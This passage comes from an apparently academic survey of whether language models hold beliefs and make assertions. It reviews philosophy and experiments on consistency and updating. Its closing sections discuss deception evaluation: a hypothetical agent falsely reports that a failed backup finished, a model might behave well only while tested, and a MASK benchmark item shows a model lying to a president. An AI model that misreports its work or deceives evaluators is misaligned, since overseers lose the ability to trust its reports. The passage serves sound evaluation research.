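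Updating norms therefore seem to apply to today's agents if two conditions hold. First, there must be norms for how beliefs change over time, which some philosophers deny. Second, the believer must be the instance rather than the model, because the model's weights do not change when the agent reads a test result.

### What a speaker owes for what it has said

Even if a model has no beliefs, consistency norms might still apply to what it says. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) say that people expect someone who makes an assertion to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, not blatantly contradict it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. A speaker who says "The museum is open on Mondays" and then "Sorry, I was wrong, it's closed" meets these expectations because she withdraws the first claim. A storyteller who describes the museum as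 open has nothing to withdraw, since she did not assert that it was.

Whether chatbots make assertions is disputed. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, fine-tuning can give a chatbot's output the function of informing people. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as ask, warn, quote and pretend, and people who complain that a chatbot made something up assume it was presenting a fact rather than telling a story. Third, advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract what they say to an impressive degree.

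On the other side, Williams and Bayne report that Gubelmann argued in 2024 that chatbots cannot assert anything because they do not form intentions. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand have not asserted it, since they did not intend to say anything. Gubelmann also pointed out that language models have no interests of their own.

Butlin and Viebahn explain why interests might matter. They argue that speakers can make assertions only if others can sanction them for bad claims. People can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and fine-tuning may make the chatbot responsive to their judgements, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts anything.

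*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that speech acts such as assertion require understanding other minds. The first premise is questionable for agents that change a program, run it again and use the result. The third may be too strict even for people, since Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults often talk to each other without working out what the other person is thinking.

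A more radical objection implies that language models' outputs cannot contradict each other at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have had a different meaning. If language models have no such intentions, then "The museum is open" and "The museum is closed" express no propositions when a chatbot produces them, so they cannot be contradictory.

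Whether consistency norms apply to what models say depends largely on whether models have intentions. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which Claude had to continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature inside the model that represented "rabbit" became active before the model began its next line, which ended in that word. This is something like an intention about what to write, but it falls short of the intention to communicate something to a reader that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

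Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They think chatbots make "proto-assertions", as a toddler does when she is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" Both have only part of what assertion requires, though their mixtures of abilities differ. Green and Michel object that assertion, like promising, doesn't come in degrees.

Responsibility for an assertion might come in degrees, even if assertion itself does not. If a toddler says she went to the zoo and later says she didn't, her parents will correct her or ask again, but they will not accuse her of going back on her word. Similarly, when a chatbot contradicts itself, users seem to have reason to point out the conflict and expect a correction, but less reason to feel wronged.

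Perhaps the commitment belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. In an example from Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for what she says in the shop. Williams and Bayne reply that an ordinary chatbot has no clear counterpart to the father, because no person is directly involved in producing its sentences. The comparison works better for a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its system issues. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks such accounts leave nobody responsible for some statements. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that covers chatbots.

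An assertion can also be defective even when its content is consistent. In Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" might well be true, yet it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. If chatbots assert anything at all, one that says the museum is open and then says it has no beliefs would produce a similar clash.

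Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this. They attributed such sentences to a woman called Robin, who either asserted them or read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added her own comment. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentences on average 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading than when she was asserting. With reasoning off, the difference was 40 points. The models' judgements thus reflected the difference between asserting a sentence and reciting it, but other tests suggested that the models were applying a remembered rule about the paradox rather than reasoning about what Robin believed. Recognising a rule also does not make anyone subject to it, since a spectator can know the rules of chess without playing.

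### Consistency as part of a product's purpose

A reference work should be consistent for its readers' sake, even though it doesn't believe or assert anything. If a dictionary gave two different dates for the first use of a word, its editors should correct it. Hofweber and colleagues note that some researchers call a system rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In this thin sense, a chatbot that people use for facts is less rational when it contradicts itself.

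This source of the norm survives most of the objections to the other two. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a chatbot's output is meaningless, but they accept that people can gain knowledge from it. A traveller who interprets one reply as saying that the museum is open on Mondays and another as saying that it is closed cannot plan her visit, whether or not the chatbot meant anything. This also gives a straightforward answer to Kolodny's question about what reason there is to be consistent, which is that people cannot plan around inconsistent replies.

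How consistent a product needs to be depends on its use. A library should hold books that contradict each other, and a librarian who removed one side of every dispute would make the library worse. The comparison between libraries and librarians in the title of Lederman and Mahowald's paper therefore matters for consistency as well as belief. A student who asks a chatbot for the best arguments for and against a tax wants claims that conflict, but if she then asks when the tax was introduced, she wants a single date.

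Makers can also change which standards apply to a product by changing what it is for. If a company sold a chatbot only for inventing stories, most of the demand for consistent facts would no longer apply, but nobody can exempt a belief from the standard of truth.

Consistency is also of little use without accuracy. If a chatbot always says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a user who asks twice will find no contradiction to make her doubt the answer. If it sometimes said "Paris", the conflict would at least prompt her to check. Training a model only to repeat its earlier answers could therefore make it more misleading as well as more consistent.

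### Whose statements must agree

Suppose two travellers ask the same chatbot, in separate conversations, whether the museum is open on Mondays. It tells one yes and the other no. If two people had given these answers, neither would have been inconsistent. To decide whether the chatbot has broken a norm of belief or assertion, we need to know whether one subject gave both answers.

If the subject is the model, it gave both answers, but they might still reflect a single coherent credence. A model with a credence of 0.8 in a claim, by the Minimal Assent Connection, will say no about one time in five by chance if it answers only yes or no. Its credence in the opposite claim could still be exactly 0.2, as coherence requires. Its fault would then be giving flat answers that hide its uncertainty.

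According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects the model as the subject of belief because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any single set of beliefs to fit it. The last reason may be too strong for ordinary factual questions. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its answers after another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. Instances of a model may therefore share many beliefs and differ on some.

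If each instance is a separate subject, the conflicting answers the travellers received are no more inconsistent than two tour guides disagreeing. Both instances may even have responded well to their evidence, for example if one traveller had pasted in an out-of-date brochure. Contradictory answers within one conversation would still count against the instance that gave them. A particular machine would be a much less suitable subject, because companies often spread one conversation over several machines and run several conversations on the same machine.

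A company may also switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers prefers to treat the subject as the thread, the series of successive instances that carry on the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. The new model cannot use the keys and values that the old one stored, so it has to process the whole transcript again and form its own representations. If the switch had come after the first words of Claude's rhyme, the new model might have aimed for "habit" instead of "rabbit".

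This seems a good reason not to count a contradiction across the switch as one believer's mistake, but it is less persuasive for assertion. When a new employee takes over a case, the firm still has to stand by or withdraw what the previous employee told the customer. A chatbot's user may not even know that the model has changed.

Keeling and Street attribute beliefs to the character. They respond to Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, since separate data centres may process each step. In their view, a character emerges from the exchange as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do. It is not inside any one model, and it can persist even if several models produce its replies. They argue that it has beliefs because attributing beliefs to it is the only efficient way to predict how the conversation will go.

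On this account, a character that called the museum both open and closed would have contradicted itself, whichever models were involved. Two characters in a debate could disagree without breaking any norm. Since these characters emerge within a conversation, the travellers presumably spoke to different characters.

Beckmann and Butlin add two possibilities based on personas, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A mind might last for the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active, or it might consist of the mechanisms in the model that produce that persona in any conversation. If the second is right, both travellers spoke to the same helpful assistant, and its answers conflict.

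Personas can also change partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin asked Qwen 3 32B "who are you?" ten times in a conversation where it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored keys and values from its earlier replies to move the persona back towards the assistant, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This was a small, preliminary experiment, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

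Suppose an assistant says early in a conversation that it is not conscious, then says that it is after a change of persona. If each persona is a separate mind, the two statements do not conflict. If the mind is instead the model instance that runs the whole conversation, it has reversed its view, perhaps without good evidence. Beckmann and Butlin compare the change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as the same man, and he kept his memories, just as the new persona keeps access to the earlier conversation.

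Using coherence to identify subjects could make the consistency norm empty. One of Chalmers's criteria for a subject is that its apparent beliefs and desires are coherent, and this is also a main attraction of personas. But if every contradiction counted as a sign of a new subject, no subject could ever contradict itself. So we need to distinguish subjects by something other than the contradiction in question, such as whether the model has changed or the persona has shifted on unrelated topics. If neither has happened and the chatbot still gives both answers about the museum in one conversation, it is hard to attribute the conflict to a second speaker.

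The table shows what follows for norms of belief and assertion, assuming that these norms apply to chatbots and that the chatbot neither retracts an answer nor gets new evidence.

| Subject | Conflicting answers in two conversations | Conflicting answers in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | May break a norm, unless chance explains them | Same |
| Instance | Break no norm | Break a norm, unless the model has changed |
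| Thread | Break no norm | Break a norm, even if the model has changed |
| Character in one conversation | Break no norm | Break a norm if the same character gives both |
| Persona across conversations | Break a norm if the same persona gives both | Same |

The demand for consistency that comes from purpose applies whichever row one chooses. Even if the travellers spoke to two different minds, or to no mind at all, they used one product to answer one factual question, and they will have good reason to complain about it if they compare answers.

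## How consistent language models are when tested

If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, her opinion shows in the probability she states, whether she orders a test, and the bets she would accept. Someone who knew some of these could guess the others. Smolin and Wilder asked whether an observer who attributes a degree of belief to a language model can likewise predict its other answers. They did not try to settle what belief is.

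They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Medicine.* The model read the profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf.* In this game, players with secret roles try to find out who among them is a werewolf. The model read the transcript of an unfinished game and judged whether a particular player was one.
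- *Social science.* The model read about a survey experiment and judged whether people in one condition would have a higher average result than people in the other.

The model answered 16 questions about each case, in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 covered four levels of risk, with three wordings for each. At one level, the model had to:

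- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%;
- decide about screening on the assumption that missing an ill patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not.

If z is the probability that the patient is ill, the bet is worth 2z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive only when z is above 1/3. The average loss is 2z without screening and 1 − z with it, which gives the same threshold. A risk-neutral model that had a stable degree of belief and followed its instructions would therefore answer all three questions the same way.

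### From sixteen answers to one number

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model makes four assumptions:

1. For each case, the language model has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for how strongly it believes the claim.
2. When the language model states a probability, the stated number varies at random around z.
3. Each decision depends on z through the formula below, where A and B are constants for that question and B is positive.
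4. Given z, the 16 answers are independent of one another, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

odds of "yes" = A × (z / (1 − z))^B

A and B together set the threshold, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. B sets how abruptly the answers change there. If A is 2 and B is 1, the threshold is 1/3, and the language model answers "yes" 33% of the time when z is 0.2 and 67% of the time when z is 0.5. If A is 16 and B is 4, the threshold is still 1/3, but those percentages become 6% and 94%.

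Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from about two thirds of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out z from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

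Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two of the domains and two of the three wordings, then predicted the answers for the third domain and third wording. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models, but not for the weaker ones.

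One hidden number per case seems to have been enough, since allowing two, or a more flexible formula, barely improved the predictions. Schwitzgebel argues that a single number often cannot summarise an in-between believer like Juliet, whose reactions conflict with her arguments. The models showed little sign of such a conflict, but all 16 answers were considered judgements about a single claim. Juliet would probably be consistent too if researchers asked only for her considered judgements.

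The hidden number does not have to be a belief, because anything that ordered the patients in the same way would predict the answers equally well. It could be how closely each profile resembles descriptions of people with kidney disease, for example. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The design also does not distinguish a model's beliefs from those of a character it is playing. All the questions were plain ones, and a model that consistently played a doctor would produce the same pattern.

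### Framing and chance differences in reasoning

Weaker models often had different thresholds for wordings that should have been equivalent. For example, many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the matching decision about screening. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

A model may use a different threshold for bets without having inconsistent beliefs. A cautious person might think an illness fairly likely and still decline a favourable bet on it. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether these framing effects are irrational. Their method can show that a model's decisions under each wording depend on the same z, in which case the wording has changed how the model acts on its degree of belief rather than the degree of belief itself. The method cannot show why the wording has this effect. The word "bet" might make the model more cautious, lead it to treat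 the question as a game, or prompt it to play a character who dislikes gambling.

They found that about half of the variation in the probabilities stated by Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 depends on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. Each model reasoned about a case five times, then stated a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain. The share would be 1 if answers varied only between pieces of reasoning and were always identical after the same one, and 0 if the reasoning made no difference.

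This experiment comes closer to separating inconsistent belief from a change in who holds the belief. If each instance is a separate believer, two instances that reason differently and reach different probabilities are not contradicting each other. A change of character is a less natural explanation because every instance received the same neutral request to reason about the case, but the experiment did not check for one directly.

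### Whether choices match stated probabilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases for each of four medical tasks, about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, which they ran with both minimal and high reasoning.

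The main test checks whether a model uses information that it does not report. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the stated probability included all the model's information about who was ill, those 20 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 80. If they are ill more often, the diagnoses reflect information missing from the stated probability.

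All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was really ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

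A second test checked whether decisions shifted towards diagnosing the disease as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the results were compatible with no shift at some levels of probability. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, decisions shifted in the opposite direction.

Yamin and colleagues also proved that any model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly rational agent whose beliefs are the probabilities the model states. They assumed nothing about what the agent wants. But passing would not show that the model has those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

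A model can also fail the first test when its report is sincere. If the stated probability varies at random around a stable degree of belief, a decision will add information beyond that probability even when both come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they used all 16 answers to estimate z, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth. The two papers measure the leftover information differently, so the comparison is rough. Because each probability and decision came from separate conversations, a mismatch could also arise because two instances reasoned to different views.

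A simpler test is whether models bet on events in the direction their stated beliefs would suggest. Yamin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Pal and colleagues ran this test and concluded, in the words of their title, that models' "confidences don't align with their actions". Yamin and colleagues point out that the study lacked a formal account of when beliefs and bets should correspond. Without one, a refused bet doesn't show that a model's belief is unstable, because the model might be cautious or following a rule against gambling.

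A model's explanations can also fail to match its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options that differed in several graded attributes. They compared the attribute a model said mattered most with the one its choices depended on. The choices followed a predictable pattern, but the models' explanations captured only part of it. This mismatch concerns the model's own decision-making, and it can occur even if the model's beliefs about the options are consistent, just as a person with consistent beliefs about a flat can be wrong about why she chose it.

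### Whether stated probabilities obey the axioms

Earlier studies tested probabilities against one another without asking for decisions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used identities that follow from the axioms, such as

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, wind 0.4, and both together 0.3, it should give 0.6 (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3) to at least one of them happening. The models often broke such identities, with errors similar to people's. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for events with mid-range probabilities, as people's answers do.

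*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares answers from different conversations with answers from a single dialogue. It tests normalisation, which requires the probabilities of all the alternatives to add up to 1, and monotonicity, which requires a model to be no more confident in a claim than in anything the claim entails. It also tests extensionality, which requires equal confidence in different descriptions of the same event. Models often broke these rules across conversations, but stronger models mostly obeyed them within one dialogue.

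If the believer is a single instance of the model, running in one conversation, then inconsistencies across conversations don't violate any norm. Coherence within a conversation is harder to interpret, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. If it has already given rain a probability of 0.7, it can get 0.3 for no rain by subtraction, without having had any view about the weather beforehand. A person who wanted to appear consistent could do the same.

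Yamin and colleagues tested another consequence of the axioms, the law of iterated expectation. If a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being a smoker, a 50% chance of being ill if he smokes and a 10% chance if he doesn't, its overall probability of illness should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26. The models usually deviated more from this law than a statistical method trained on the true frequencies, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well at matching decisions to probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test.

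Coherence also constrains how a model should respond to its own answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the martingale property, which requires a model's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it will have after its next observation. If a model's confidence would rise on average after that observation, the model should already be more confident.

To test this, *From Drift to Coherence* has a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Suppose the model first gives answer A a probability of 0.7, which then rises to 0.9 if it answers A and falls to 0.5 if it answers anything else. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which is higher than 0.7, so the model breaks the rule. In the experiments, probabilities did drift in this way early in the sequence.

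The model's own answers are not new evidence about the question, so if the drift is a change in belief, it looks unjustified. But the model may only be continuing a text in which one speaker has started to favour A. The test would detect the drift in either case, but researchers could separate the two by presenting the earlier answers as another person's guesses. If the model was only keeping the speaker consistent, it should then drift less.

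### Updating on evidence

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured the information processing gap, their term for how far an update deviates from one by Bayes' theorem, the rule behind conditionalization. Some methods led to nearly Bayesian updates. Others followed a rule of thumb the model had learned, and these often did better on the task itself.

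This can happen when a model misjudges the strength of the evidence. Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease and that a test is positive for 90% of the ill. The model estimates that the test is positive for only 10% of the healthy, but the true figure is 50%. An exact update from the model's own numbers would raise the probability of disease after a positive result from 0.1 to 0.5, but the correct answer is about 0.17. A model that moved only halfway, to 0.3, would be less consistent with its own numbers but closer to the correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probability estimates about the world are themselves inaccurate.

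*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests models from five families that have had only pre-training. It measures how well changes in a model's credences correlate with the changes Bayes' theorem requires, and reports higher correlations for larger and more capable models. But a high correlation does not mean that the updates are the right size, because a model whose updates, measured in log odds, were always half as large as they should be would still get a perfect score.

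Hofweber and colleagues, who deny that such models have beliefs, would have to explain the result by saying that people who write about evidence usually respond to it sensibly, so a model that predicts their text well will look as if it updates well. The experiment cannot rule this out. It also tested the models only in one plain use, without having them play a different character for comparison.

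*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system that searches for surprising scientific hypotheses, includes an example in which a model started with a strong belief in a hypothesis and was then given experimental results. The probability it assigned to the hypothesis dropped to 0.51, as if it had no earlier view. Combining the earlier belief with the new evidence by Bayes' theorem gave 0.74. The model may have overreacted to the results, or it may have treated them as premises it was supposed to reason from, which would be acceptance rather than belief.

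*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the updates that models state during games with updates measured inside the network. In the early rounds, the internal updates were much closer to Bayes' theorem than the stated ones, but updating got worse as the games went on. A badly updated statement therefore does not always mean that the internal state is equally bad. The gap could come from poor reporting or from the model saying what a player in the game would say aloud, and the comparison does not show which.

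Researchers also mean different things by "belief" in this work. *BASIL* (2025) uses the word only for the probabilities a model states when asked, and makes no assumption about what produces them. It compares the probability a model states after seeing new evidence with the one that follows from its earlier stated probability. Such a test can show that two statements are inconsistent, but not whether the model changed its mind, attitude or character.

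### How incoherent answers can be predictable

Evidence that models are predictable is compatible with evidence that they are incoherent. Suppose a model's hidden number for a claim is z, and it always gives z + 0.1 as the probability of the claim and 1.1 − z as the probability of its denial. When z is 0.7, it gives 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who has worked out z can predict both answers exactly, but they always add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

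Smolin and Wilder would not detect this fault, because they never ask for the probability that the patient is healthy. Their measure of concordance also depends only on whether the predictions put cases in the right order, so it would not change if a model added 0.1 to every probability.

A model's answers can be coherent within each conversation but unpredictable between conversations. For example, a model could pick a random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each conversation, give a claim that probability, and give the claim's denial the remaining probability. Its answers would obey the axioms of probability every time, but nobody could use its answers in one conversation to predict those in the next.

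Some of the apparent conflict also comes from comparing different models and tasks. Zhu and Griffiths tested models released by 2023, which are much older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study. Yamin and colleagues found only small mismatches between the strongest models' words and decisions. But none of their models was reliably best at obeying the law of iterated expectation, so greater capability may improve some kinds of consistency more than others.

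Predictability might seem too easy to achieve if it doesn't require coherence. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent. Describing an agent this way is useful only if the description includes some standard for how beliefs, statements and actions should fit together. In Wilder's study with Smolin, that standard was fairly weak. A higher z had to make "yes" more likely, and one number had to serve for all the questions. People meet standards like this and still break the axioms of probability, so a model's incoherence does not by itself show that it has no beliefs. It is, however, a reason not to treat the model's stated probabilities as exact credences.

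### Revising beliefs without probabilities

There are also norms for revising beliefs that are not stated as probabilities. The best-known account is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it.

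Suppose a man believes that everyone at the bakery starts work at five and that Dana works there, so he also believes that Dana starts at five. He then learns that she starts at nine. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes revision as two steps, together called the Levi identity. He first gives up enough beliefs to avoid a conflict, which might include his belief about the bakery's hours or his belief that Dana works there. He then adds the new belief.

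*AGM-Bench* tests whether language models follow six of AGM's rules, or postulates. On their usual definitions, these require the following:

- *Success*: the revised beliefs include the new claim.
- *Consistency*: the revised beliefs do not contradict one another, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- *Inclusion*: revision adds only the new claim and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
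- *Vacuity*: if the new claim fits with the old beliefs, revision simply adds it and whatever then follows.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent claims lead to the same revised beliefs.
- *Preservation*: if the new claim fits with the old beliefs, none of them is lost.

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes the idea behind such postulates as minimal change. If the man learned instead that Dana has a brother, he should still believe that the bakery opens early. *AGM-Bench* also covers postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl about several revisions in a row. One implies that someone who learns that an animal is a bird, and then that it is a penguin, should end up with the same beliefs as someone who learns only that it is a penguin.

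The Success postulate is hard to apply to chatbots, because a good chatbot should not accept everything it reads. If a user insists that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that keeps saying it is in Paris violates Success but responds well to its evidence as a whole. AGM is about what to do with information after deciding to trust it.

A test of this kind also cannot easily distinguish belief from supposition. If the prompt supplies both the original claims about the bakery and the new one, a model can follow every postulate by treating them all as premises of a puzzle, without believing that Dana exists. A high score would then show skill at reasoning from suppositions, though a model could also score low just because its logic is poor. A better test would start from claims the model learned in training and check whether the revision affects later tasks.

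### Judging someone else's assertion

Zheng and colleagues' experiment on Moore's paradox deals directly with a change in the act a speaker performs. They made three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as that a side gate is closed. The Moorean sentence is "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The coherent one ends with "but that's okay", and the contradictory one ends with "but it isn't". They asked 12 models whether it makes sense for Robin, an imaginary speaker, to say each sentence. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with public weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families.

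Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with the Moorean sentences in between. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

When Robin read the first half of the sentence from her worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Two controls tested how much of this rise came from the classroom setting. In the first, the setting raised acceptance of the coherent sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In the second, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the original rise therefore came from Robin reading those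 words rather than asserting them, though without reasoning, perhaps a quarter to a third came from the setting itself.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what Robin believed. They asked the models how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. The two sets of answers should match if a model interprets Robin's words by considering when she would say them.

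The models' predictions often did not match their explanations. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a claim is true but believes that it is false. Most models predicted that she would deny the claim and not say the Moorean sentence. But when told that she had said it, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. Depending on the model family, models made this kind of mistake in 2% to 34% of the relevant situations without reasoning and in 27% to 58% with it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, so they had evidently learned about the paradox from their training text.

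All of these questions test the model's judgements about another speaker, not what the model itself believes or whether it would assert a claim and then deny believing it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model that contradicts itself has inconsistent beliefs or has moved from asserting to playing a part. It shows only that models can respond to this difference when the speaker is Robin. To test the model itself, an experimenter could have it read a false sentence from a document and later ask it, without mentioning the document, whether the sentence is true.

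### Separating a change of belief from a change of character

Some tests put pressure on a model's answers over a conversation. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examines whether models have commitments that they keep when someone argues against them. A supplement to an earlier version of the paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted such manipulation in all five domains tested. The May 2026 version conflicts with this finding, so it remains uncertain how firmly the newest models resist.

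A model that gives in under pressure may have changed its belief, accepted the user's premise for the sake of the conversation, or started playing a character who agrees. The supplement also includes a useful control, a test that removes the model's system persona, which is the character its instructions set up. If a model resisted equally well without the persona, its resistance would not depend on playing that character, although fine-tuning could still have given it a similar character by default.

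A change of answer can also be a correction. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, rule this out by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They check whether a model's answer stays the same as the conversation grows. This separates consistency from ability, but a switch could still come from a new character with different preferences.

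In most conversations, a model can stay consistent by rereading what it has said. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tests whether a model can keep to a goal over many turns without stating it, so the model can't rely on copying its earlier answers. But the test is about goals, and someone can abandon a goal without changing any belief about the world.

Smolin and Wilder's method could be adapted to compare belief and character more directly. Researchers could repeat the 16 questions about each patient while the model played a nervous junior doctor, without giving it new evidence. If z stayed the same for each patient but the threshold for screening fell, the character would have changed only how the model acted on a shared degree of belief. If z changed, the degree of belief would seem to belong to the character. Researchers could then drop the role and ask again to see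 whether the original numbers returned.

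## Whether evaluators need to name a model's attitudes

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's files tells the office manager, "Last night's backup finished." In fact the backup failed halfway, and the log records the failure. An evaluator could explain the false statement in at least four ways:

- *Mistake.* The agent misread the log and took the backup to have finished.
- *Lie.* The agent took the backup to have failed, but said the opposite so that the manager would stop asking.
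- *Role play.* The agent treated the conversation as a training exercise and spoke as a character in it.
- *Supposition.* The manager had asked for a plan on the assumption that the backup had finished, and the agent stated this as its starting point.

The words are the same in each case, but the evaluator should respond differently.

| Diagnosis | Verdict | Remedy | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
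| Mistake | Inaccurate, not dishonest | Clearer logs, or more training in reading them | Point out the error in the log and see whether the agent corrects itself |
| Lie | Dishonest | Stop rewarding reassuring reports, and check them against the log | Vary whether the manager can see the log, and compare the reports |
| Role play | Not dishonest, but unsafe if the manager takes it for a real report | Mark exercises clearly | End the exercise and ask again |
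| Supposition | No fault if the assumption is clear | State the assumption beside each conclusion | Withdraw the assumption and ask whether the backup finished |

A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of effort, since more practice at reading logs would not help an agent that had read the log correctly. But if the manager relies on the statement and deletes the older copy, the company loses its files whichever diagnosis is right.

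### Deception and the MASK benchmark

The main reason to keep these categories is that researchers define deception in terms of belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Lying means stating something one believes to be false, so the file agent could deceive the manager without lying if it said only that the backup *ran* last night, which is true. Smolin and Wilder point out that evaluators presuppose beliefs when they define or measure such behaviour.

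Some behaviour misleads others without being strategic. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, like the poker player's. Developers can measure a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

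MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures how often models lie under pressure. It compares a model's answer under pressure with what the model appears to believe, because a false answer alone could be a mistake rather than a lie. Testers can establish the apparent belief by asking about the subject in a neutral setting or by supplying the relevant fact in the prompt.

In one item with a supplied fact, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows about an incident there, and the site's regular power cuts could explain any gaps in the records. The president asks whether all the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the prompt.

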